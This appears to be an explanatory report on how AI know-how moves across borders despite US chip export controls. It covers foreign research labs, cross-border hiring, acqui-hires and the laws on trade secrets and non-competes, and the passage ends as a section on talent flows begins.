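# Foreign research centres, hires and acquisitions as routes for AI know-how around export controls

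## What chip controls cover and what AI know-how consists of

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. Governments use such controls for weapons and for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the equipment for making them, away from China. These chip controls work mainly by stopping unlicensed shipments from crossing a border. A company can gain knowledge of how to build an AI model without anyone shipping a chip, by opening a research centre in another country, hiring a researcher who lives there, or buying a startup.

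### How the United States controls chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the American export control system. Its main legal authority over dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. BIS works largely from two lists. The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical properties, such as a chip's processing power. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without this rule, the chip controls would have a large gap, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes advanced chips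 for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors.

When an item requires a licence, companies can still apply for permission to export it. BIS can review applications case by case or apply a presumption of denial, under which it rarely grants a licence.

US officials give both military and economic reasons for the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), they want to keep a lead in chips and AI, and they worry about Chinese policies that turn commercial technology to military use. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a think-tank analysis, more bluntly describes one aim of the 2022 rules as to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". China's government has wanted a self-sufficient chip industry since well before 2022, and a 2014 policy set a goal of making it world-leading by 2030. The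 government denounces the US curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It also restricts its own exports of goods including gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. Americans disagree about selling chips to China. Some argue that sales keep Chinese companies reliant on US suppliers, and others argue that each sale fills a gap China cannot yet fill alone.

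The rules mostly tightened until early 2025. In October 2022 BIS placed Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips under export controls. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China in which the link between chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, and BIS restricted those chips too a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce. In August 2025 BIS allowed H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some stronger chips, a change that Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) calls significant.

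By early December 2026 little was passing through that opening. Washington had approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then held back imports, and around 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a BIS rule, in force since 19 November, that added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand and extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Congressional leaders had also agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead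 of the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet passed it.

Chip controls cover some knowledge as well as hardware. The licence requirement for a chip normally extends to the related software and technical information, so an engineer would need a licence to email a controlled chip design to Shenzhen. The control list has no comparable entry for knowledge of how to train a general-purpose AI model. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service counted research and development, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the parts of the chip supply chain that remained open to China.

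A further weakness of rules aimed at a named company is that they do not automatically extend to another company that takes on its staff. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group, was already on the Entity List when it sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. Huawei reportedly transferred some of its research teams and design capabilities with the business. BIS did not list Honor, which could then license technology from American firms again.

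### Four layers of know-how

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, needs three main inputs. Compute is the processing capacity used to train or run it. Data is the text, images, code and human feedback from which it learns. Know-how consists of the code, training methods, results of failed experiments and people's skills that a developer draws on to build models. Compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and few factories can make the best ones.

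Know-how comes in four layers, and they differ in how a person or company can copy them.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are a product of know-how, but they are included here because anyone who holds them can run the model without repeating the work. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule defined them as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". The rule would have controlled the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but BIS formally removed that control in November 2026. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever holds the weights still needs chips to run the model for many users, and cannot tell from them which data the developer chose or which earlier attempts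 failed. Most customers never hold the weights and use the model over the internet, and governments can restrict that access too. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the Trump administration limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

The code includes the programs that clean the data, spread the training over thousands of chips, restart the work when some chips fail, and test the result. The code is text that can be copied in seconds, but making it useful elsewhere may take much longer because developers write it around their own machines and internal tools. A rival with different chips may have to rewrite much of it, and will do so faster with help from somebody who worked on the original.

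Written methods are harder to classify, because people carry them both in files and in memory. They include internal reports, experiment logs and the settings of a training run, such as how much of each kind of data to use and in what order. They also include records of what failed. A developer that knows an approach stops working at larger scale can skip the experiment and the chip time it would have needed, which is one way know-how bears directly on chip controls. A researcher who remembers such a result can pass it on in one sentence, without any document.

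The remaining part of know-how is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by working with others who have it. In model training, it would include the judgement to stop a run whose measurements look normal, or a feel for which results from a small test will hold in a model a hundred times larger. Tacit knowledge moves to a new employer with the people who have it, and it spreads slowly there because their new colleagues have to learn it by working alongside them.

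The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, but the best-known evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in 1970 began to study scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found that no laboratory got the laser working from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one running. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins still compared science to "learning a language or culture".

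In a later case, Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly vibrations die away in the crystal, around 1980. Western groups tried for some years to repeat the measurement and succeeded only in the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western groups.

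How much AI work depends on tacit knowledge is a matter of judgement. The tacit share is probably smaller than in a physics laboratory. Computers record the settings of every experiment, and a program behaves much the same in Beijing as in California, whereas a home-built laser depends on the skill of the person who wired it. But a large training run costs too much for a team to learn through repeated failure, so people who have been through several are valuable. In the sapphire case, the Western groups eventually succeeded, so their lack of tacit knowledge delayed them but did not shut them out permanently. Delay may still be what matters for a policy meant mainly to slow a rival down.

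### Three routes across a border

The layers of know-how rarely move separately. An engineer who changes employer takes tacit knowledge and remembers written methods, but may leave every file behind. A company that buys a startup can get the files but lose the engineers if they resign soon afterwards. The table shows what each of the three routes usually transfers.

| Route | What moves | Who consents | Does a good cross a border? |
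|---|---|---|---|
| Research centre abroad | Code, written methods and tacit knowledge, between offices of the same company; local staff may later take some of it elsewhere | The parent company, and the host government that lets it operate | Not necessarily; the work can pass over the company's network and through visits |
| Hiring | Tacit knowledge and remembered methods | The researcher and the new employer; the old employer usually has no say | No, though a person often does |
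| Purchase or stake | In a purchase, potentially all four layers; with a stake, whatever access the investor negotiates | Buyer and seller, plus any government with power to review the deal | Usually not; ownership can change while everything stays in place |

Each route rests on an agreement between particular parties. This excludes theft by hackers or insiders, published research, open models whose weights anyone may download, and copying a model by training another one on its outputs. In practice, a route can overlap with theft. A researcher may lawfully accept a job abroad and also steal a drive full of code, in which case only the hire counts as one of the routes in the table.

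China's government has publicly endorsed all three routes. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) quotes a July 2017 plan in which the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster recruitment of top AI talent worldwide. The council also urged support for overseas mergers, equity and venture investments, and research centres, and encouraged foreign AI companies to set up research centres in China. Much of this resembles what any government trying to build up an industry might want.

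Hannas and Chang, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged that the main practices behind transfers of AI technology to China were not illegal. They listed American subsidiaries in China and investments in companies as legal transfers, and espionage and insider operations as illegal ones. They put state talent programmes in a third category, "extralegal", because outsiders can seldom see the arrangements well enough to say whether they are lawful. They believed that many transfers, possibly most, were unmonitored and unknown outside China, which makes the total hard to estimate.

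Hannas and Chang's 2019 assessment predates the chip controls by three years and covers flows in only one direction. The United States also draws on foreign know-how. Hannas and Chang themselves proposed, among other remedies, that Washington increase immigration of people skilled in AI, which would bring know-how to the United States through hiring.

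## Research centres that companies run in other countries

A company usually opens a research centre abroad because the people it wants to hire live there. Setting up a new operation instead of buying an existing business is called greenfield investment, and governments have few ways to stop it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, but it generally has no authority over a lab that a foreign company builds from scratch.

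### How a lab abroad moves know-how

A company usually places a foreign research centre in a city with strong universities and, often, competitors whose staff it can recruit. These recruits bring what they learned elsewhere, so know-how flows to headquarters from the start. Hiring a well-known professor is especially useful because former students tend to follow.

Headquarters then decides how much access to give the new staff. They need some, because they can do little on a large model without the company's code, internal reports and time on its chips. This access moves know-how across a border within the company. The staff also pick up tacit knowledge by working with visitors from headquarters and by spending time there themselves. They send back code and results, and some of the best accept a transfer to headquarters.

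Know-how leaves a company when its researchers publish or quit. Published papers can be read anywhere, so they give the host country no special advantage. But researchers who quit often look for work nearby and take unpublished know-how with them. If a host country gains more from a foreign lab than other countries do, much of the difference probably comes from researchers who quit.

A company can reduce the loss of know-how by limiting a foreign lab's access to its best models and chips. But researchers without that access are less useful to headquarters and have more reason to join a local rival.

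### Where American companies put their AI labs

The most detailed public map of these labs is several years old. *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* (Heston and Zwetsloot, 2020) covers Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Heston and Zwetsloot compiled lists of AI labs from company websites and news reports, then checked them with company representatives. Amazon had no separate AI labs and Apple did not discuss its research. The other four companies had 62 labs as of October 2019, including 23 run by Google. About 68% of the 62 labs were outside the United States. European countries, mainly the United Kingdom and France, had 19% of the total, Israel and China 10% each, and India 8%.

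A count of labs doesn't reflect their size, so Heston and Zwetsloot also estimated where the staff worked. They searched LinkedIn for employees of all six companies who listed at least one of 46 AI skills, such as computer vision. In May 2020, 68% of these people worked in the United States, and nearly half worked around San Francisco or Seattle. Coincidentally, 68% of the labs were outside the United States. The staff estimate may undercount China, where LinkedIn is less common.

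About 85% of the labs in North America and Europe did some basic research, while most labs in countries such as India and Israel concentrated on applied research or development. Heston and Zwetsloot concluded that companies went abroad mainly for talent, and less for lower costs or access to local markets. They also found signs that US immigration restrictions pushed companies to open labs abroad. If the United States refuses a researcher a visa, an American company may therefore share its methods with that person at a lab in Toronto or Beijing.

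These numbers are out of date. They predate ChatGPT and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, and there appears to be no later count that is equally broad. The American presence in China in particular has changed a great deal since 2019.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft opened its Beijing lab in 1998. Bill Gates appointed Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born AI researcher, to build it, and called the lab a chance to tap China's "deep pool of intellectual talent". The company hired hundreds of researchers, who did pioneering work on speech, image and face recognition, according to *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024), a New York Times report. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had spent more than $1 billion on research and development in China over ten years.

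The lab's best-known result spread through publication. In 2015 four of its researchers, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, described residual networks, in which each block of layers learns a correction to its input instead of a completely new output. This made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers. Neither Microsoft nor China could keep the idea to itself, and developers everywhere adopted it. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, also uses it. Kaiming He later joined Facebook in the United States, and Sun became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company.

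Other alumni took senior posts at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, or helped to found startups such as the facial recognition company Megvii, which later contributed to China's national surveillance system. CTech's *Microsoft once saw China as unthinkable to leave*, which draws on Reuters reporting from August 2026, says that alumni also include senior executives at SenseTime, another facial recognition company, and at DeepSeek, which develops language models. It puts Microsoft's attrition rate in China at roughly 17% in the mid-2010s, before the company reduced it to below 10%. At 17% a year, half of a group leaves in under four years, compared with more than six years at 10%.

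American officials worried about these departures, and about the chance that China might hack or infiltrate the lab. The Biden administration privately asked Microsoft about the lab while drafting limits on American investment in China. Microsoft's leaders, including its president, Brad Smith, defended the lab, arguing that it had produced important breakthroughs. The officials' concerns leave out this benefit to Microsoft, but it comes from the same staff as the risk, since researchers who can produce a breakthrough for Microsoft can also produce one for Alibaba.

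As a compromise, Microsoft kept its research lab in China but placed restrictions on it. It kept researchers in China off the small teams that had early access to GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023. It also restricted work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, and it blocked the hiring of students and researchers from universities with ties to China's military.

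Microsoft also began to build places where its researchers from China could work without the limits it set there. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft Research Asia was seeking visas to move top AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada* (2023) puts the number at 20 to 40. The lab denied that it was leaving China, and according to The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver*, Microsoft said it would staff Vancouver from its labs around the world. By January 2024 Microsoft was saying openly that some researchers would move from China. Two people with knowledge of the Vancouver lab told the New York Times that its researchers could freely use the computing power and OpenAI systems needed for cutting-edge research. A researcher who moved there from Beijing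 could thus gain access to tools that Microsoft withheld in China.

In 2024 Microsoft offered transfers to far more employees. South China Morning Post (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported 700 to 800, most of them working on machine learning. CTech later put the number at 1,000 engineers and said that only about a third agreed to move to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay close to their families. Microsoft confirmed offering transfers but gave no details, so the proportions rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, tighter limits on a foreign lab can drive know-how into local companies faster than ordinary turnover would.

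Microsoft Research Asia is still open in 2026, though Microsoft came closer to closing it than it admitted at the time. In January 2024 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said there had been no discussion of closing the lab. But four people told the New York Times that shutting or moving it had been discussed, and two of Reuters' sources later said Microsoft had considered closing its research operation in China before deciding to relocate top researchers. The lab's *About us* page now lists staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. Microsoft opened the Singapore lab in July 2025.

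Microsoft has shrunk elsewhere in China. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) reports that at least 15 of its branch offices and joint ventures there closed in five years. China brought in only 1.5% of Microsoft's global revenue, according to a company figure from 2024. Microsoft stayed partly because it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies abroad and partly, according to two of the people who spoke to Reuters, because it wanted access to Chinese engineers.

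### The other American labs in China

IBM announced in August 2024 that it would disband its research and development division in China, cutting more than 1,000 jobs. The decision covered its China Development Lab and China System Lab, according to Qian's *IBM to Shut China R&D Division, Impacting 1,000 Jobs* (2024). Google, which pulled its search engine out of China in 2010, also reduced its presence there over the years. In 2019 the highest-ranking US military officer accused Google of indirectly helping China's armed forces through its work there, which Google disputed (Heston and Zwetsloot).

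Amazon's cloud division had run an AI lab in Shanghai since 2018. In July 2025 Wang Minjie, a scientist there, wrote on the Chinese social network WeChat that the company was dissolving the team because of "strategic adjustments" between China and the United States. Verdict quoted Wang looking back on a "golden era of foreign research labs". Caixin's *Amazon to Shut Down Shanghai AI Lab Amid Strategic Shift* (2025) described the lab as the cloud division's last overseas AI lab. TechNode's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI research lab amid US-China tensions* (2025) noted that Amazon confirmed staff cuts to Caixin but did not directly confirm a full closure. A source with direct knowledge told AFP that the lab had shut. Amazon was cutting jobs worldwide at the time, so politics may not have been the only cause.

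It is unclear what the closure kept from China. The Shanghai team had published more than 100 papers and contributed to the Deep Graph Library, open-source software for training neural networks on networks of linked data, such as a map of who buys what. Anyone could already read the papers and use the software, and staff who stayed in Shanghai could take their skills to Chinese employers. The closure did stop Amazon from passing new know-how to the Shanghai team and receiving new ideas from it. How much that matters depends on how much Amazon had been sharing, which outsiders do not know.

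### Baidu's lab in Silicon Valley

Chinese companies have also set up research centres in the United States. In 2014 Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, hired Andrew Ng, a prominent American AI researcher, and gave him a budget of $100 million. Ng built a team in Silicon Valley, close to Stanford University and Google. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist with little background in machine learning, joined the team in November 2014. Greg Diamos, an early team member, pushed for the hire after reading code Amodei had written at Stanford, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025).

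The Baidu team worked on speech recognition and had enough computing power to try larger models and more data than most academic groups could. Amodei recalled seeing "very smooth trends" as the researchers increased model size and data. A few years later, other Baidu researchers, including Diamos, studied such trends systematically.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues examined whether a developer could forecast the benefit of more training data before paying for it. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they divided a large training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model that performed best on each portion. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time on graphics chips.

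In all four tasks the error followed a power law, meaning that it was roughly proportional to the amount of training data raised to a negative power. Each doubling of the data therefore cut the error by about the same percentage. For translation the exponent was about −0.128, so doubling the data removed about 8% of the error and a tenfold increase removed about a quarter. Across the tasks the exponents were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35. Theorists had generally predicted −0.5 or −1, which would have meant much faster gains. Better model designs lowered the error at every data size but did not seem to make the curve steeper. With very little data a model does hardly better than guessing, and with enough data the error should level off at an amount that nothing can remove.

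Scaling laws are valuable to a company because they let it use a few cheap experiments to predict whether a large training run is worth the chips. Baidu's researchers published the idea in 2017, but OpenAI became the company best known for acting on it, with GPT-3 in 2020. Dario Amodei, a former Baidu researcher, led that project. Heewoo Jun, who co-wrote the 2017 Baidu paper, also moved to OpenAI, where he worked with Amodei and others on a 2020 paper that extended scaling laws to images and video.

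By then the Silicon Valley lab had lost many of its people. Former members told Big Technology that staff left because of turf battles over the technology and interference from powerful figures in China. Ng declined to comment. The account also compresses the timeline, since Amodei left for Google well before the scaling paper appeared, and Hestness was still presenting the lab's research under Baidu's name the following year, in *Your deep learning applications want scale* (2018). In a16z's interview *Improving AI*, Amodei described spending about a year at Google Brain and about five at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which Amodei now runs. Amodei has since called for export controls on chips to China.

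Baidu paid for its Silicon Valley lab and owned the lab's work, but American companies probably gained more from it. They hired its staff and could read its papers as easily as Baidu's managers could. The location made it easy for Baidu to recruit, but it also made it easier for richer or more attractive employers to hire those recruits away. A parent company also has to use what its foreign lab finds, and quarrels between the lab and headquarters can prevent that even when headquarters receives every document.

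### Chinese and Gulf labs abroad

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is now the clearest example of a Chinese developer spreading one research organisation over several countries. Seed, its AI research unit, has labs in China, Singapore and the United States. In October 2026, Seed set up an Alignment & Preparedness team to work on the safety of its models and began recruiting ten researchers worldwide (AsiaOne, *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive*, 2026). The team has hubs in China and the United States, and its work includes automated vulnerability testing, risk monitoring and the safety of AI agents (Tech Times UK, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts*, 2026).

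Even a team of ten safety researchers would usually need close access to the company's strongest models. Members on both sides of the Pacific would share know-how with each other in ordinary working meetings. Both governments have reason to want some of that knowledge widely shared, such as how to stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's files, but the same meetings could also cover how the agent became so capable.

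Public evidence on the other Chinese companies is thinner, and much of it concerns how their labs began. In 2017 Tencent opened an AI lab near Seattle, Microsoft's home region, under Dong Yu, who had worked at Microsoft Research. Other Chinese companies were getting talent from Microsoft's Beijing lab at the time. Also in 2017, Alibaba launched its DAMO Academy, a research programme with a planned budget of $15 billion over three years and labs in China, the United States, Israel, Russia and Singapore. The Singapore group later built language models for Southeast Asian languages, a kind of local adaptation that Heston and Zwetsloot also found among American labs.

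A Chinese company's lab in Singapore can recruit people who would hesitate to move to Beijing, and can make it easier for the company to use chips in foreign data centres. Daniels (2023), in *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem*, wrote that the Chinese government had urged AI companies to look for opportunities in Southeast Asia, partly to reach talent and data in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Chinese investment in the region's AI companies still lagged behind American investment.

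A government can restrict what a foreign-owned lab sends back to its parent, as the United States did with Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Futurewei could no longer send American-made technology covered by the controls to headquarters without a licence. Within about two months Huawei cut more than 600 of Futurewei's roughly 850 jobs. The listing did not close the lab, but it blocked much of the technology transfer that made the lab worth funding. Huawei kept a large research network in Europe, with centres in cities including Zurich, Paris and Munich. An Entity List entry is still a limited tool for this purpose, because it covers only technology subject to US export rules, which generally exclude published research.

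The Gulf states have money and energy for AI but relatively few experienced researchers. In May 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, opened a lab in Silicon Valley as part of its Institute of Foundation Models, which also works in Abu Dhabi and Paris. The university's president, Eric Xing, was previously a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Like Baidu a decade earlier, MBZUAI went to where people who had trained large models already lived, but it shares more of its work than Baidu did. The institute has released training data and code along with the weights for models in its K2 family, so American and Chinese developers can study methods that commercial labs normally keep private.

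### How much host countries gain

The case for blaming foreign labs for China's rise in AI depends on what would have happened without them. Heston and Zwetsloot quote an industry expert who believed that China's AI sector would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened its Beijing lab. This is plausible, given how many senior people passed through the lab, but their success doesn't prove it. Microsoft picked some of the country's strongest young researchers, and many of them would have done well at a university or in California, though some who went to California might never have returned to China. Microsoft rejects the broader charge that its research has helped the Chinese military.

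Economists have tried to measure such effects in other industries. In *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018) used administrative records of all international joint ventures in China, in which a foreign and a Chinese company share ownership. They found that technology reached both the ventures and their Chinese partners. Other Chinese firms in the same industries also gained, even after allowing for the extra competition. They estimated that these wider gains were perhaps twice as large as those from wholly foreign-owned companies. Firms that did a lot of research benefited most.

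*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2020) examines the car industry in China, which had required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures in return for access to its market. The paper compares detailed quality ratings of car models and finds that a Chinese company's own cars tended to be strong in the same respects as those of its foreign partner. This suggests that the Chinese company had learned from the partner rather than just improving along with the rest of the industry. But shared ownership explained only 8.3% of the quality improvement in these companies' own models between 2001 and 2014. Workers who changed jobs and suppliers who served several carmakers also spread know-how, whether or not the companies had an ownership link.

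Neither study gives a number that applies to AI. A car factory needs suppliers of physical parts, and a joint venture gives a local partner a stake and often a right to see the technology, whereas Microsoft Research Asia is a wholly owned lab. The evidence from joint ventures suggests that whole ownership might make the lab's spillovers smaller, though the finding about research-heavy firms points the other way. AI researchers also publish far more than car engineers do, so a Beijing startup could have learned some of what it got from Microsoft by reading papers. The carmaking result about workers who change jobs applies best to AI, since it does not depend on who owns the company they leave.

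## Hiring researchers and whole teams across borders

A researcher who wants to work for a foreign company needs a job offer and perhaps a visa. American employers sometimes need a licence before sharing controlled technology with foreign staff, but the main legal limits come from employment contracts and trade secret law, which differ considerably between California and China.

### What a researcher may take to a new job

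Courts generally distinguish an employee's own skill from the employer's trade secrets. An employee who knows how to find the fault in a failing training run, for example, may use that skill anywhere. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Source code, model weights and internal reports usually qualify. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied internal documents about Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

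Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. It can count as a trade secret in the United States, and the official commentary on the model law that California adopted mentions research proving that a process will not work. But the former employer would have to show that somebody used the knowledge, and a company that never tries a method leaves little evidence of why. A researcher may also remember only that methods of a certain kind tend to disappoint, which is closer to general skill than to a trade secret. In practice, trade secret law probably does not stop researchers from taking most of this knowledge to a new employer.

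A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after quitting. California has treated these clauses as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as for owners who sell their business, and since 2024 its statute has applied this rule wherever the employee signed the contract. OpenAI therefore cannot use a non-compete to stop a researcher in San Francisco from joining Google or Tencent the next day. It could still sue over stolen trade secrets, but if the researcher joined Tencent, much of the evidence might be in China, where American judgments are difficult to enforce.

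Chinese law gives employers more power than California law does to stop departing staff from joining a rival. A company can hold senior managers, senior technical staff and others who owe it a duty of confidentiality to a non-compete for up to two years after they leave, as long as it pays them every month. If the contract names no amount, the default is 30% of the person's former average pay. Yet non-competes evidently did not keep some of ByteDance's technical specialists from joining a direct rival. Nearly 70 left its Seed unit within about a year, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

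British courts also enforce non-competes they consider reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in London on paid leave for up to a year. The researcher still moves, but by then some of what they know is out of date.

### How an acqui-hire works

A company can hire a whole team through an acqui-hire, in which it offers jobs to a startup's founders and core researchers and pays the startup for a licence to its technology. The startup passes much of the money to its investors to compensate them for holding shares in a company that has lost its best people. The startup survives as a legal entity, often with a new chief executive and its existing product. It usually keeps its debts, leases and lawsuits, so the buyer doesn't take them on.

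Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the Californian developer of a chatbot called Pi, is unusually well documented because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it and described its terms in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees, which the CMA understood to mean almost the whole team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring, and increased Inflection's line of credit. The CMA kept the sums confidential, but RTTNews' *UK's Antitrust Regulator Clears Microsoft, Inflection AI Partnership* (2024) put the deal's potential value at about $650 million.

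Microsoft also agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for technical support during a transition period. Inflection still owned its code and models, but at least at first, its new staff also needed help from the people who had just left.

Three later deals followed a similar pattern. Google hired from Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Windsurf, which made a coding tool. Nvidia hired from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models.

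| Deal | Announced | Reported value | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and almost all the staff | The company, its technology and Pi |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 researchers | The company, most of its staff and its chatbot service |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | The company and most of its staff |
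| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff | The company and its cloud service |

The sums suggest how much buyers will pay for people. Character.AI's Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, left Google in 2021 and returned through the licence deal. OpenAI nearly bought Windsurf for about $3 billion. When that deal failed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and took a licence, and within three days another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. The reported price for Groq was almost three times its valuation a few months earlier, although Nvidia was also paying for chip technology.

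An American company must notify regulators before a large purchase of shares or assets. Hiring staff is not such a purchase, and lawyers generally do not treat a non-exclusive licence as one, because the startup can still use the technology and license it to others. The buyer can therefore complete the deal at once, and a regulator that objects has to investigate afterwards. *M&A in the AI Era*, a law firm's overview by Barlow, Kumayama and colleagues (2025), describes acqui-hires as one way big technology companies have responded to antitrust scrutiny. They noted in June 2025 that the US Federal Trade Commission was still investigating the Inflection deal, more than a year after the staff had moved.

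Foreign investment screening has a similar gap. It usually applies only when a foreign buyer gains control of a business or takes a stake in one, and a company that hires people and licenses code may do neither.

### The UK finding on Inflection

Microsoft told the CMA that no merger had taken place. It said that the Inflection employees it hired had each decided to resign, that others had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that its job offers did not depend on a minimum number of people accepting. It said it had bought the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Microsoft argued that it had obtained only "factors of production", as any employer does when it recruits, and that Inflection kept control of its own products.

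The CMA disagreed. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business, so the buyer need not acquire a legal entity. Following an earlier Supreme Court judgment, the CMA considered whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have obtained by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market. It also considered whether any extra benefit came from those people and assets having operated together at Inflection.

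The CMA found that both were true. AI products become obsolete quickly, so existing intellectual property is unlikely to stay valuable unless a capable team keeps developing it. The team was therefore the core of the business, and its members could carry on Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. The CMA concluded that the core team and its know-how would have been enough on their own to make up an enterprise, though the licence strengthened the case. The CMA had already said in its guidance that a transfer of employees alone might be enough, but it had not considered an acqui-hire of this kind before, according to the law firm Weil.

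The CMA found that it had the power to review the deal, but cleared it on 4 September 2024 because Pi had few users, rivals did not see it as much of a threat, and they could easily copy its features. Germany's competition authority also closed its inquiry, which Barlow and colleagues attribute to Inflection's limited market presence.

The finding fits the evidence on tacit knowledge, but it would do little to keep know-how from leaving a country. The CMA could act partly because Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK visits to chatbots, counting OpenAI's products as Microsoft's. A team with no released product would add nothing to such a share. Because the CMA was looking for harm to competition, a foreign company could also hire a team with valuable secrets and few customers and still get approval.

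All four deals in the table were between American companies. Public examples of acqui-hires between American and Chinese AI developers are hard to find. They may be rare, but such deals can avoid the usual filings, so nobody can count them reliably. A foreign company can also recruit a small group with ordinary job offers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, three Google DeepMind researchers in Zurich who had often worked together, to open an office there. Meta hired all three about seven months later. Three American companies in turn thus had access to the shared know-how of a group based in Switzerland.

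### Which way researchers move

The broadest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026). It traces the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people who wrote the 5,823 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The career histories came from the website that handles the conference's submissions, where researchers enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

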